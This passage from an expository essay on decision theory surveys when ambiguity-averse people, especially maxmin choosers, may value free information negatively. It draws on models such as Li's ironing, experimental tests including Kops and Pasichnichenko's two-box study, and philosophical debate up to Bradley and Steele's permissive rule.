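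Li calls the replacement "ironing", because it smooths out the payoffs of f on E. Ironing also removes any hedge between those payoffs and the payoffs outside E. Let f be the bet on green-or-yellow and E the event that the ball isn't yellow. Given E, the bet is worth 0, so ironing replaces its payoffs on red and green with 0, leaving a bet on yellow alone, which is also worth 0. The original bet was worth 2/3, so ironing has removed a hedge. Given E, the bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3, so the ironed bet pays 1/3 on red or green and 1 on yellow. It is worth 1/3, the same as the original bet, which had no hedge to remove.

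Folding back irons the act f on every possible signal. If the signal will tell her which of several events has happened, she can iron f on the first event, then iron the result on the second, and so on. Under Event Complementarity, no step raises the value. The final act pays a fixed amount after each signal, and its value is the one that folding back gives f. So f is worth at least as much without the signal as with it. Conversely, if ironing some act on some event raised the act's value, she would welcome a signal that revealed whether that event had happened and, if it hadn't, the exact state.

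The proof assumes that she doesn't care whether she learns the whole truth early or late, as long as she learns it all at once, so her aversion is to learning in stages. Li's example is Bob, an economics student who has applied for jobs and avoids the online forums that post news of interviews. Bob may have a fair idea of his overall chance of getting a good job, and of the chance that demand in his field is weak, but little idea of his chance of getting a good job if demand is weak. News about the market would force him to rely on the probability he knows least about.

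When the person can also choose among several acts, Li splits the value of a signal into two parts. The first is the gain from matching the act to the signal, which is never negative. The second is the change in the value of an act that she keeps whatever she hears, which is never positive under Event Complementarity. A partial signal is worth having only if the gain exceeds any loss. This person also never objects to having more options, whereas Siniscalchi's sophisticated chooser may pay to have one withdrawn, so an experiment could tell the two explanations apart.

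Every maxmin chooser who fits Li's model satisfies Event Complementarity, and is indifferent to receiving a signal, whatever the act, only if the prior set is rectangular for that signal. But more ambiguity aversion doesn't always mean more aversion to information. In the green-or-yellow bet, someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 values the bet at 2/3, whether or not they will learn if the ball is yellow. The maxmin chooser values it at 2/3 without that news and at 0 with it, because the news removes a hedge. A more cautious chooser, who enlarges the prior set until it is rectangular, values the bet at 0 either way, so the news does no harm.

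Other ambiguity-averse rules give mixed results. A person who follows Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule penalizes distributions far from a reference model instead of excluding them, and is always indifferent to partial information about a fixed act. Under the smooth model, people are averse to partial information about bets with known odds, but may like it for other bets. In one of Li's examples, a ball is red with probability 1/3, and the probabilities of green and yellow are either 2/9 and 4/9 or the reverse. Expecting to hear whether the ball is yellow lowers the value of a bet on green-or-yellow from 0.667 to 0.659, but raises the value of a bet on green alone from 0.314 to 0.324.

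### Learning the odds

*Ambiguity and the value of information* (Snow, 2010) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In Snow's model, an ambiguity-averse person assigns second-order probabilities to the distributions that might be the right one, and information that reduces ambiguity has positive value.

The following example uses a smooth model of this kind. An urn holds 100 balls, of which either 30 or 70 are black and the rest are red, and a person thinks the two cases are equally likely. She can bet on either colour, and a correct bet pays 1. Each bet has a 0.3 chance of winning in one case and a 0.7 chance in the other. If she is ambiguity-averse, she values each bet at less than the average of 0.5. In one version of the model, she values it at the geometric mean, √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. If she could learn which case is true, she would bet on the more common colour and have a 0.7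 chance of winning in either case, so the information is worth about 0.24 to her. It is worth 0.20 to someone who is indifferent to ambiguity, and 0.40 to a maxmin chooser, who values each bet at 0.3 without the information.

The full-revelation argument also applies here, with the possible distributions in place of the states. Under each distribution, the informed person does at least as well as she would have uninformed, so any rule that respects such improvements gives the information a value of at least zero.

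Snow's result is consistent with Li's and with the two-urn problem because the information is different. Learning the name of an urn removes a hedge but leaves the ambiguity, whereas information about the contents removes the ambiguity. Both kinds of information fit in the same model, so a person with second-order probabilities can pay to learn the contents of an urn and also pay to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

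Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, studies information about the odds without any second-order probabilities. His decision-maker sees how often every signal occurs, as if they had run the same experiment an unlimited number of times, and then considers every distribution of the state that fits those frequencies. One experiment ranks above another if the worst-case payoff after seeing its frequencies is always at least as high. Adding noise to an experiment can only enlarge the set of distributions that fit, and the worst case over a larger set can't be better. In this setting, a noisier experiment never helps, and the decision-maker needs no commitment.

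### Signals of unknown reliability

So far, every signal has had a known probability in each state. The accuracy of real advisers and instruments is often uncertain, which can make a signal harmful even when the chooser knew the odds beforehand.

Suppose a friend glimpses a ball drawn from an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls, and names its colour. A bet pays 3 for black and −1 for red, so without her report it is worth 1. The chooser knows only that the friend is right between 50% and 90% of the time. If she says "black", the probability of black is at least 0.5, so the chooser bets. If she says "red", the probability of black could be as low as 0.1, which would make the bet worth −0.6, so the chooser declines.

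Before she speaks, the chooser can see that this policy does badly if she is only guessing. The chooser would turn down half of the bets for no reason, and the policy would be worth 0.5. Her report therefore has a value of −0.5 by either method of valuing it, even though she is certainly no worse than a coin toss. Once she says "red", the worst case changes from her being unreliable to her being reliable. If the chooser knew that she was right at least three quarters of the time, her report could do no harm, because declining after "red" would be correct whatever her exact accuracy.

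Several economists have developed general theories of such signals. According to *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), Wang (2024) treats which experiment produces the signals as a further unknown, and gives two ways of ranking experiments, one that holds for any attitude to ambiguity and one for maxmin choosers. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues, 2024) examines when a sender who wants to influence a receiver gains by deliberately leaving it unclear which of several experiments lies behind a message.

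Eichberger and Pasichnichenko allow some probability to remain unassigned, belonging to a group of possibilities but not to any one of them. They value this part between its worst and best outcomes, depending on the person's attitude to ambiguity. In their example, someone must guess which of two equally likely urns is the true one, and a correct guess pays 1.

| | Green | Blue | Green or blue, unknown |
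|---|---|---|---|
| Urn I | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Urn II | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Without further information, a guess about which urn is the true one is worth 1/2. Before guessing, the person can see a ball drawn from the true urn. If the ball is green, the probability of urn I is at least 6/11, because urn I has at least six green balls and urn II has at most five. The probability of urn II is at least 2/9, which leaves 23/99 unassigned. If the ball is blue, the probability is at least 5/9 for urn II and at least 3/11 for urn I, which leaves 17/99 unassigned. An ambiguity-averse person who counts the unassigned part at a quarter of its full value expects about 0.6 after either colour, so seeing the ball is worth about 0.1. Someone who counts the unassigned part at zero, as in the worst case, still gains about 0.05 from seeing it.

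Eichberger and Pasichnichenko then add ten balls whose colours and urns are unknown to the person. They find that seeing a ball can now have negative value for some attitudes to ambiguity. For someone who counts the unassigned part at zero, their formulas give a guess a value of about 0.33 without seeing a ball and about 0.27 after seeing one.

The loss depends on how the person values the signal. Their model does this in two stages, like folding back. If the person instead valued the whole plan of guessing urn I after green and urn II after blue, the worst case would be 11/30, or about 0.37, and seeing the ball would still be worth a little. The friend's report is harmful under either method, so it is stronger evidence that unreliable signals can hurt.

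Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also prove a version of Blackwell's theorem for people who are neutral towards ambiguity about which signal will arrive, whatever their attitude to ambiguity about the state. One source counts as more informative than another only if the beliefs it produces average out to the beliefs the other produces. By that standard, seeing a ball isn't more informative than seeing nothing, because it increases the share of probability that is unassigned. In the original example, that share rises from zero to about a fifth, whichever colour appears. With the ten extra balls, it rises from a third to about 0.6.

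## Do people turn down free information because of ambiguity?

Testing whether people avoid information is hard, because someone who has learned a fact can't go back to choosing without it. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) avoided this problem in *A Test of Information Aversion* by using two boxes with the same description. They ran the experiment with 115 participants at Heidelberg University in late 2019.

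Each box held 21 balls. Five were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and the other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. Before anyone made a choice, a participant drew a ball from Box K (for "known") and everyone heard its colour but not its number. Nobody learned the colour of the ball from Box U (for "unknown").

Each participant then faced three choices:

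- On Box U, they bet on either "1 or 2" or "3 or 4". A correct bet paid €10 and a wrong one €4.
- On Box K, they chose between the same two bets, but each payoff was €0.50 higher.
- They then said which of the two bets they had chosen they would rather have.

On Box U, the bet on 3 or 4 is a perfect hedge because fewer 3s means more 4s, so it wins on exactly eleven of the 21 balls. But if participants learn that the ball is green, they know the bet wins only if the ball is a 3, and they don't know how many 3s there are. If they learn that it is blue, they have the same problem with the 4s. Learning the colour removes the hedge, just as learning the name of the urn did in Bradley and Steele's example. Kops and Pasichnichenko therefore took a preference for Box U, despite the lost bonus, as a sign that the participant gave the colour a negative value.

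### How large a bonus a maxmin chooser needs

Suppose a maxmin chooser thinks a box holds between four and seven 3s. Without knowing the colour, the chooser has an 11/21 chance of winning the bet on 3 or 4, or about 0.52. If the ball is green, it is one of the five 1s or the four to seven 3s, so the worst-case chance that it's a 3 is 4/9, or about 0.44. The worst-case chance that it's a 1 is 5/12, or about 0.42, so the chooser still bets on 3 or 4. The figures are the same if the ball is blue. A win pays €6 more than a loss, so for a risk-neutral chooser the drop from 11/21 to 4/9 lowers the bet's worst-case expected value by about €0.48. Kops and Pasichnichenko value the signal by folding back, so €0.48 is also the smallest bonus for which this chooser would accept it.

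More generally, let the number of 3s lie within ε of 5.5. Once the chooser learns the colour, the worst-case chance of winning is (5.5 − ε)/(10.5 − ε) for the bet on 3 or 4, and 5/(10.5 + ε) for the bet on 1 or 2. The second is larger when ε is above √21/2, or about 2.3, so the chooser then switches to 1 or 2.

| Number of 3s thought possible | Bet after either colour | Bonus needed, folding back | Bonus needed, valuing the plan |
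|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 3 or 4 | €0.14 | €0 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 or 4 | €0.48 | €0 |
| 3 to 8 | 1 or 2 | €0.84 | €0.29 |
| 0 to 11 | 1 or 2 | €1.27 | €0.29 |

In the first two rows, learning the colour doesn't change the bet, so only someone who folds back counts a loss. In the last two rows, the chooser ends up with a bet that wins on ten balls instead of eleven. Someone who values the plan counts that as a loss of 1/21 of €6, or €0.29, which is less than the €0.50 bonus. So if the experimenters had offered the colour and the bonus together in advance, a risk-neutral maxmin chooser who valued plans would always have accepted.

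### Who gave up the bonus

Of the 115 participants, 71 (61.7%) preferred their bet on Box U and so gave up the €0.50. A risk-neutral or risk-averse person who assigned a single probability to each event would not have done this. Whatever such a person believed about the number of 3s, they could have bet on the more likely number once they knew the colour, which gave them at least an even chance of winning. That makes the bet on Box K worth at least €7.50 on average, against €7.14 for the better bet on Box U. This holds even if they thought the two boxes had different contents.

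However, random answers would have produced 50%, and 61.7% is not far above that, though the difference is statistically significant. If everyone who didn't really want to avoid the colour had answered at random, a true rate of about 23% would have produced this result.

Two further choices on Box U measured attitudes to ambiguity. One was between a bet on 1, which wins on five balls, and a bet on 3, which wins on anything from none to eleven. The other was between "1 or 4", which wins on five to sixteen balls, and "3 or 4", which wins on eleven. Kops and Pasichnichenko classed people as ambiguity-averse if they took the known odds both times. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

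| Attitude to ambiguity | Participants | Gave up the bonus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 | 54% |
| Seeking | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The ambiguity-averse gave up the bonus more often than the others, as the theory predicts. But slightly more than half of the people who gave it up were classed as neutral, and maxmin can't explain their choice. A risk-neutral maxmin chooser gives up €0.50 only if ε is above about 1.6, and anyone with ε above 0.5 would take the known odds in both of the extra choices and so be classed as ambiguity-averse. Maxmin can therefore explain at most 30 of the 71 people who gave up the bonus. If the ambiguity-averse had given it up at the same rate as everyone else, about 21 of them would have done so, only about nine fewer than did.

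A broader kind of ambiguity aversion might explain more of the refusals. People often dislike unknown odds when their chance of winning is about one half, but not when it is low. In this experiment, 83% took the known odds when the chance was about one half, and only 44% did when it was about a quarter. Most of the "neutral" group (56 of the 68) took the unknown odds in the low-chance choice and the known odds in the other. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same, because the bets they chose had slightly better odds if 3s and 4s are treated as equally likely. But so would someone who dislikes ambiguity only when the chance of winning is near one half, as it is for the bets on Box K, so we can't use the two extra choices to distinguish these two kinds of people.

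Maxmin also predicts that many people who refuse the information will change their bet. If people think in whole balls and in ranges centred on 5.5, any range wide enough to make them give up the €0.50 bonus also makes them switch from "3 or 4" to "1 or 2". But only 39% of those who gave up the bonus changed their bet between the boxes, compared with 30% of those who kept it, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Kops and Pasichnichenko infer that the refusals weren't a by-product of dynamic inconsistency. With so few people, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Ambiguity-averse people changed their bets more often than the others (51% compared with 28%).

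### Indifference, confusion and the two boxes

Some participants may not have cared which bet they got. Kops and Pasichnichenko asked them to rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 5. When they dropped the people who gave the lowest rating, the main results held, though the share of neutral people no longer differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level.

Confusion is harder to rule out, since the bets on Box K take more thought. The link with ambiguity aversion suggests that the answers weren't all noise. On a five-point scale, the people who gave up the bonus were 1.14 points less sure of their choice on Box K than on Box U, while the others were 0.41 points less sure. The people who gave up the bonus could have disliked the ambiguous odds, but they could also have found Box K confusing and avoided it. In the published version, *Testing negative value of information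 and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) report that neither an aversion to complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the results.

A more basic problem is that nobody in the 2020 experiment turned down any information. All the participants already knew the colour of the ball from Box K when they saw the decision sheets, so they could not choose to avoid it. Their last choice was between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, much like Ellsberg's original choice between two urns. To conclude that they would have refused to hear the colour, we have to assume that people who like a bet less after either colour would also pay in advance not to hear it. People who fold back would do so, but people who value the plan might not. For example, a maxmin chooser who thinks there are between three and eight 3s prefers Box U after hearing "green" and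 gives up the bonus. But if they value the plan, they would have accepted the colour and the bonus together beforehand.

The participants were also young, with an average age of 23, and the sums were small. Men made up 35% of those who gave up the bonus and 55% of the rest, a difference the theory does not predict.

Kops and Pasichnichenko suggest that ambiguity aversion may also help explain political echo chambers and why many Americans avoid evidence for evolution. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment with coloured balls, and people have many other reasons to avoid news that threatens their politics or faith.

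### Messages that may be false

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) asked 91 Princeton undergraduates to put a price on a signal before they received it. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, and a correct bet on the colour paid $20. The computer then displayed the signal, a message stating the ball's colour, which could be false. Whether it was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions.

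Suppose a maxmin chooser thinks the message has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being true. Before the message, each colour has a probability of exactly 50%. After a message naming either colour, the probability of each colour could be anything from 20% to 80%, so the worst case for a bet on either one falls from 50% to 20%. An ambiguity-averse person who updates prior by prior should therefore value the bet less after any message, and should pay not to see one. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same prediction, because every distribution makes the two messages equally likely.

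Participants stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of the bet, with and without a message. In a separate question, they chose between no message and a message with the prize raised or lowered by up to $5. Shishkin and Ortoleva dropped two people who gave senseless answers more than once, and sorted the rest by how they valued bets on known and unknown urns.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
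|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Valued it the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued it more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave the message a negative value | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| Gave it zero value | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Gave it a positive value | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Most of the ambiguity-averse people didn't react as predicted. The median person in this group valued a bet on an unknown urn $2.50 below a bet on a known one. If they were as wary of the bag of chips as of the unknown urn, the message should have lowered their valuation of the bet by about the same amount, but the median change was zero. People who were more ambiguity-averse didn't react more strongly either, once Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two outliers.

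Quite a few participants gave the message a negative value, but ambiguity-neutral participants did so at least as often as ambiguity-averse ones, so something other than ambiguity must have put many of them off. They may have disliked dealing with a message that seemed useless, and a similar dislike could explain some of the refusals by ambiguity-neutral participants in Heidelberg.

Ambiguity-seeking people mostly valued the bet more after the message, as the theory predicts for them, so not all participants ignored the messages. But when the ball came from an unknown urn, a third of the ambiguity-averse also valued the bet more after the message, and only 17% valued it less. This doesn't contradict maxmin, because doubts about the urn and doubts about the message can offset each other. Suppose someone considers two theories. In one, red has a probability of 0.3 and messages are true 70%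 of the time, and in the other the two figures are reversed. After the message "red", both theories give red a probability of 0.5, so the message creates a hedge against the doubts about the urn.

Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two kinds of explanation for why ambiguity-averse people did not react to the message when betting on the known urn. One is that people use a different updating rule. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule fits the pattern, because under it an ambiguity-averse person sticks to the best plan made in advance and would not react to the message, while an ambiguity-seeking person would. The other is that people update in the usual way but first decide whether to take a message in, and ignore those that could only do harm. If so, they are ignoring information as Savage said anyone could, and they don't need any power to commit themselves.

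People probably find it easier to ignore a message that may be false than a fact. Someone who reads "red" on a screen can decide that the message means nothing and the odds are still even, but they can't pretend that a green ball they have seen come out of the box might be blue. That could be why the Heidelberg participants reacted to the colour when the Princeton students mostly didn't react to the message. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including how they measured the value of information.

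### Changing one's mind after the news

Other experiments have tested whether ambiguity-averse people change their plans when news arrives, which violates dynamic consistency, or stick to them, which violates consequentialism.

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, used a small version of the three-colour urn, with ten yellow balls and twenty that were blue or green in unknown proportions. Ninety people in Mannheim chose between bets on yellow and blue, and between bets on yellow-or-green and blue-or-green. Each winning bet paid €4. They then made both choices again, supposing the ball wasn't green. Six people said they had no preference in at least one choice, which left 84 to analyse.

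Of these subjects, 46 were ambiguity-averse. After the news, 35 of them satisfied consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, six did the reverse, and five satisfied neither. Nobody with Ellsberg's preferences can satisfy both in this design. Random answers would have satisfied consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time, so the ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent less often than random answers would have been. The published version, *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), confirms that subjects act in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency, especially if they are ambiguity-averse.

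The same experiment helps decide between updating rules. After the signal "not green", prior-by-prior updating favours yellow and maximum-likelihood updating favours blue. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse people who satisfied only consequentialism, 29 chose yellow and six chose blue.

These participants only imagined the news. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 people in Rotterdam real news, using a design close to the two-urn problem. A bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, and the unknown split between blue and yellow was the same in both halves. For a prize of €10, participants picked a colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even.

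Picking blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones is a perfect hedge because it always wins on 67 of the 200 cards. Picking red for both wins on only 66. Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even, which removed the hedge, and chose a colour again.

Among the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The 47% figure understates how often the news changed people's choices, because 18 of the 51 had picked red for both from the start and stayed with it. They gave up one winning card in 200, worth €0.05, perhaps because the hedge was hard to spot. Of the 22 who started with the hedge, 17 switched to red after the news and four kept to their plan. Among the ambiguity-neutral participants who started with the hedge, only two, or 10%, switched to red.

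This is good evidence that a signal can break a hedge and change what ambiguity-averse people choose. But Bleichrodt and colleagues didn't tell participants in advance that they would get news or choose again, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone foresaw the change. They suggest telling participants in future experiments, which would separate naive choosers, who never refuse free information, from sophisticated and resolute ones.

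## Is refusing free information irrational?

Experiments on how people respond to ambiguous news can't show how they ought to respond. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who devised the coin toss that a maxmin chooser would rather not see, could find no justification for paying to avoid free information. The only theory they knew of that never leads people to do so is maximising expected utility with a single prior that is both proper and countably additive. A prior is proper if its probabilities add up to 1, and countably additive if the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

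Someone whose probabilities are not countably additive may refuse free information even with a single prior. Suppose a fair coin determines how a machine picks a positive whole number. After heads, it picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, every number is equally likely, so each has probability 0. (Countable additivity rules this out, because an endless list of zeros can't add up to 1.) Every number has a positive probability after heads and probability 0 after tails, so seeing any number raises the probability of heads to 1. Before the number appears, a bet that pays 2 on tails and loses 1 on heads is worth 0.5. Afterwards it is worth −1 whatever the number is, so this person would decline it and get 0. They would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to see the number before betting.

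Savage's axioms don't require countable additivity, so even his theory allows cases like this. Neth found that people with a single prior can also refuse free information if they doubt that they will update correctly. But a maxmin chooser can refuse it in a case that involves only one coin toss, with no infinite lists or self-doubt.

### The charge of absurdity

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, made the refusal of free information part of a wider case against treating Ellsberg's preferences as rational. They needed a test of rationality that didn't assume the answer, and in a 2008 working-paper version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, they used one from Gilboa and Schmeidler, the inventors of the maxmin rule. By this test, a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone takes them through an analysis of it without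 giving them any new facts.

Some common errors fail this test. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often judged an event less likely than one of its special cases. People who make this mistake usually recognise it once someone explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's preferences should also fail the test once people see their consequences in decisions that unfold over time.

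Their most striking example is about sunk costs. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Before a ball is drawn, a bettor may pay a fee for a bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. The bettor then learns whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor bets on black or red, and a correct bet also pays 10.

For someone with Ellsberg's preferences, the best plan is to bet on black if they didn't pay the fee, because black has known odds, and on red if they did, because red and yellow together have known odds. By the time they bet, the fee is gone, the ball isn't yellow, and the two bets offer the same payoffs whether or not they paid. Someone who sticks to the plan therefore lets a sunk cost determine their bet, which economics courses teach students not to do.

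A person who doesn't stick to the plan avoids the sunk-cost problem, but either pays to avoid the news or, if naive, makes choices that leave them worse off whatever happens. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg preferences are a mistake with an understandable cause. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be wary, and people carry that habit into laboratory experiments where the odds aren't rigged.

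This explanation may be right about Ellsberg's urn, but it doesn't help someone who has only a range of probabilities and must still decide. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that where beliefs come from and how to allow for doubts about one's model are important questions, but they don't think theories of ambiguity aversion have answered either.

### Whose embarrassment?

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) replied that the critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, were reporting their own tastes. He argued that they might be embarrassed to choose as their examples describe, but that no basic principle of rationality requires everyone to feel the same, and he wrote that he did not. The three things in the title are dynamic consistency, consequentialism and full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity.

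He accepts their test but wants to apply it earlier, when the person thinks over their preferences, including how those preferences will change after news. If the person still endorses them, a critic who objects to how they cope with the inconsistency needs an objection other than the inconsistency itself. Refusing information is one way of coping, in which the person gives up the benefit of knowing more to gain the benefit of being unable to change their mind.

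Siniscalchi requires at least that preferences be transitive and never lead to a choice that is worse than another in every state. He rejects naive choice for this reason, as his opponents do. But refusing information seems to break the same rule. In the two-urn problem, whatever the marble's colour, a chooser who pays 0.9 to avoid hearing the name of the urn and then bets ends up 0.9 worse off than if they had listened and bet anyway.

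Siniscalchi answers that listening and betting anyway is not an available option, because the chooser knows they would decline the bet after hearing the name. Much of the dispute depends on what "available" means. Paying to avoid the name is wasteful if an option is available whenever nothing physically prevents the chooser from taking it, but the payment buys the best result they can get if an option is available only when they would actually take it.

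Two other replies appeared alongside Siniscalchi's. Sujoy Mukerji, who helped develop the smooth ambiguity model, defended the use of ambiguity models in economics. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, sided partly with the critics. He agreed that existing theories hadn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposed that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. He argued that robust choices depend on the context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Insisting on those conditions anyway leads to ambiguity aversion, which he called "semi-rational".

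### Odysseus and the mast

The best-known defence of refusing free information compares it to the story of Odysseus, which Bradley and Steele retell. He has to sail past the Sirens, whose song will make him jump overboard and drown. He would most like to stay on deck untied, but he knows he would jump, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. If he were going to stay on board anyway, the ropes would only make him uncomfortable, but it would be silly to tell him that he could have avoided them by not jumping.

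The comparison with Odysseus helps the maxmin chooser less than it seems to. The song drives Odysseus mad, which gives him a good reason to distrust his later self. The chooser's later self has learned something true, updated on it correctly and applied the same rule as before. If the rule is good, it's hard to see why the earlier self should want to stop the later one from following it. Odysseus also wants to hear the song, and the ropes let him listen safely. A chooser who could commit to betting would likewise have no reason to avoid learning the urn's name.

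Turning down information is not unusual when several people are involved. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which neither of two players knows which of two equally likely states is true. The second player can play safe or gamble on either state. If the first player cooperates, the second gets 2 by playing safe, 3 by gambling on the right state, and 0 by gambling on the wrong one. The second player therefore plays safe, the first cooperates, and each gets 2.

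Now suppose the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. The second player will gamble on the right state, so the first would get nothing for cooperating and stops doing so. The second player then ends up with at most 1.5, and is therefore rational to turn the information down, even though both players maximise expected utility. Osborne thought this could happen only in games, because someone deciding alone can ignore what they learn. Wheeler says this is wrong, because a single person with a set of probabilities can face the same problem.

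In Bradley and Steele's committee example, no member would have a reason to avoid learning the name of the urn if they were deciding alone. But they all prefer that the committee not learn it, because the committee would then decline the bet.

A real committee in this position could avoid the loss by handing the later decision to the member who thinks the colours are evenly split between the urns. That member would bet on either urn, and every other member values that plan at 1, the same as not listening. The committee's loss comes from its procedure for settling disagreements, so its members have a reason to change the procedure. It's less clear that one person can do this, because to bet after hearing "X", they would have to act on one probability from the middle of their range while still believing that the others might be right.

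### Ignoring what one has learned

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) recommend accepting some information but not using it. Their example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and who learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts or how much more common.

Suppose one in ten patients with these symptoms has tuberculosis, the rest have flu, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The doctor's prior set contains every possible link between address and disease that keeps the overall rate at one in ten. If the doctor ignores the address, she diagnoses flu and is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the link is. Updating on any address leaves her with a probability of tuberculosis that could be anything from 0 to 1. Her best option in the worst case is then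 to toss a coin between the two diagnoses, which is wrong 50% of the time. So updating does worse under every distribution in the set.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that in cases like this no way of using the address has a better worst case than ignoring it. If the doctor diagnosed tuberculosis only in patients from the north of the city, all of those patients might have flu. The proof assumes that the doctor knows nothing about the link between address and disease, and that the harm of a wrong diagnosis doesn't depend on the address. A doctor who knows something about the link may do better by using the address.

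Ignoring information is different from refusing it. The doctor who ignores the address still has it on file, and can use it if a study later shows where tuberculosis is common. A doctor who refused it would want to keep it off the form, perhaps at some cost. Ignoring the address breaks the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Refusing the address doesn't break this principle, because the doctor never receives the evidence, but it does break a separate maxim that one should seek out evidence when it is free. Bradley and Steele think Good confused the principle with the maxim when he presented his theorem as a proof of Carnap's principle.

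So Grünwald and Halpern's result doesn't support paying to avoid information. If anything, it counts against it, because someone who can ignore the address at no cost gains nothing by paying not to see it. They acknowledge that ignoring it can be difficult. After seeing the address, a doctor who had planned to diagnose flu will prefer to toss the coin. The doctor needs some way to stick to the plan, though in medicine a habit or a clinical guideline might be enough.

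Grünwald and Halpern also give a reason not to avoid the problem by adopting a single prior for convenience. Suppose the rate of tuberculosis is now 45%, and the doctor knows nothing about where people with either disease live, so for each disease she treats every possible proportion living in the north of the city as equally likely. The first patient comes from the north and turns out to have tuberculosis. When a second patient comes from the north, Bayes' rule raises the probability of tuberculosis from 0.45 to about 0.52, and the doctor switches her diagnosis to tuberculosis because of one earlier case. If the address has nothing to do with the disease, this diagnosis is wrong 55% of the time, whereas the diagnosis she would have made by ignoring the address is wrong 45% of the time.

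Good's theorem guarantees that the information was still worth having by the doctor's own prior. But that guarantee is only as reliable as the prior, which the doctor chose because it was easy to calculate with. The choice of prior would hardly matter with many more patients, but with only a few, a person who never refuses free information may predict worse than one who sometimes disregards it.

### A rule that permits the refusal but never requires it

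Bradley and Steele present the problem as a trilemma, three claims that each look true but can't all be:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- A rational person may have a set of probabilities instead of a single one.
- Every plausible rule for choosing with such a set sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein would give up the second claim, which Bradley and Steele regard as a last resort. Another option is to call evidence free only if the decision rule would never have you pay to avoid it, but that makes the first claim true by definition and therefore empty. Bradley and Steele prefer to weaken the first claim, so that rationality sometimes permits a person to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

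Maxmin fails even this weaker standard, since it requires the chooser in the two-urn problem to refuse the information. Bradley and Steele favour the non-dominated-set rule, also known as maximality, which excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. After the chooser hears "X", the bet's expected utility ranges from −1 to 3, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. Neither option is worse under every distribution, so the rule permits both. The same is true after "Y".

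This makes it harder to judge the value of listening in advance, because the chooser can't predict what they will do afterwards. Bradley and Steele have each committee member list every value listening might have. Mrs. Black, who is sure all the black marbles are in X, values the bet at 3 after "X" and −1 after "Y".

| What the committee does | Mrs. Black's value for listening |
|---|---|
| Bets only after "X" | 1.5 |
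| Bets after either name | 1 |
| Declines after either name | 0 |
| Bets only after "Y" | −0.5 |

If not listening costs a small fee δ, Mrs. Black values it at 1 − δ, which lies inside this range. A member considers one option worse than another only if its highest possible value is below the other's lowest. By that standard she finds neither option worse, so the committee may either listen or pay not to.

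The general proof combines this idea with Good's theorem. If any committee member were in sole charge, they would pick their favourite act after each signal, and by Good's theorem listening would be worth at least as much to them as not listening. The permissive rule never excludes a member's favourite act, because an act that is best under one distribution can't be worse than another act under all of them. So the member's list of possible values for listening always includes the value it would have if they were in charge. The highest value on that list is therefore at least the value of not listening, and no member can rule listening out. Under maxmin the proof fails because the committee is certain to decline after "X", which excludes Mrs. Black's favourite act.

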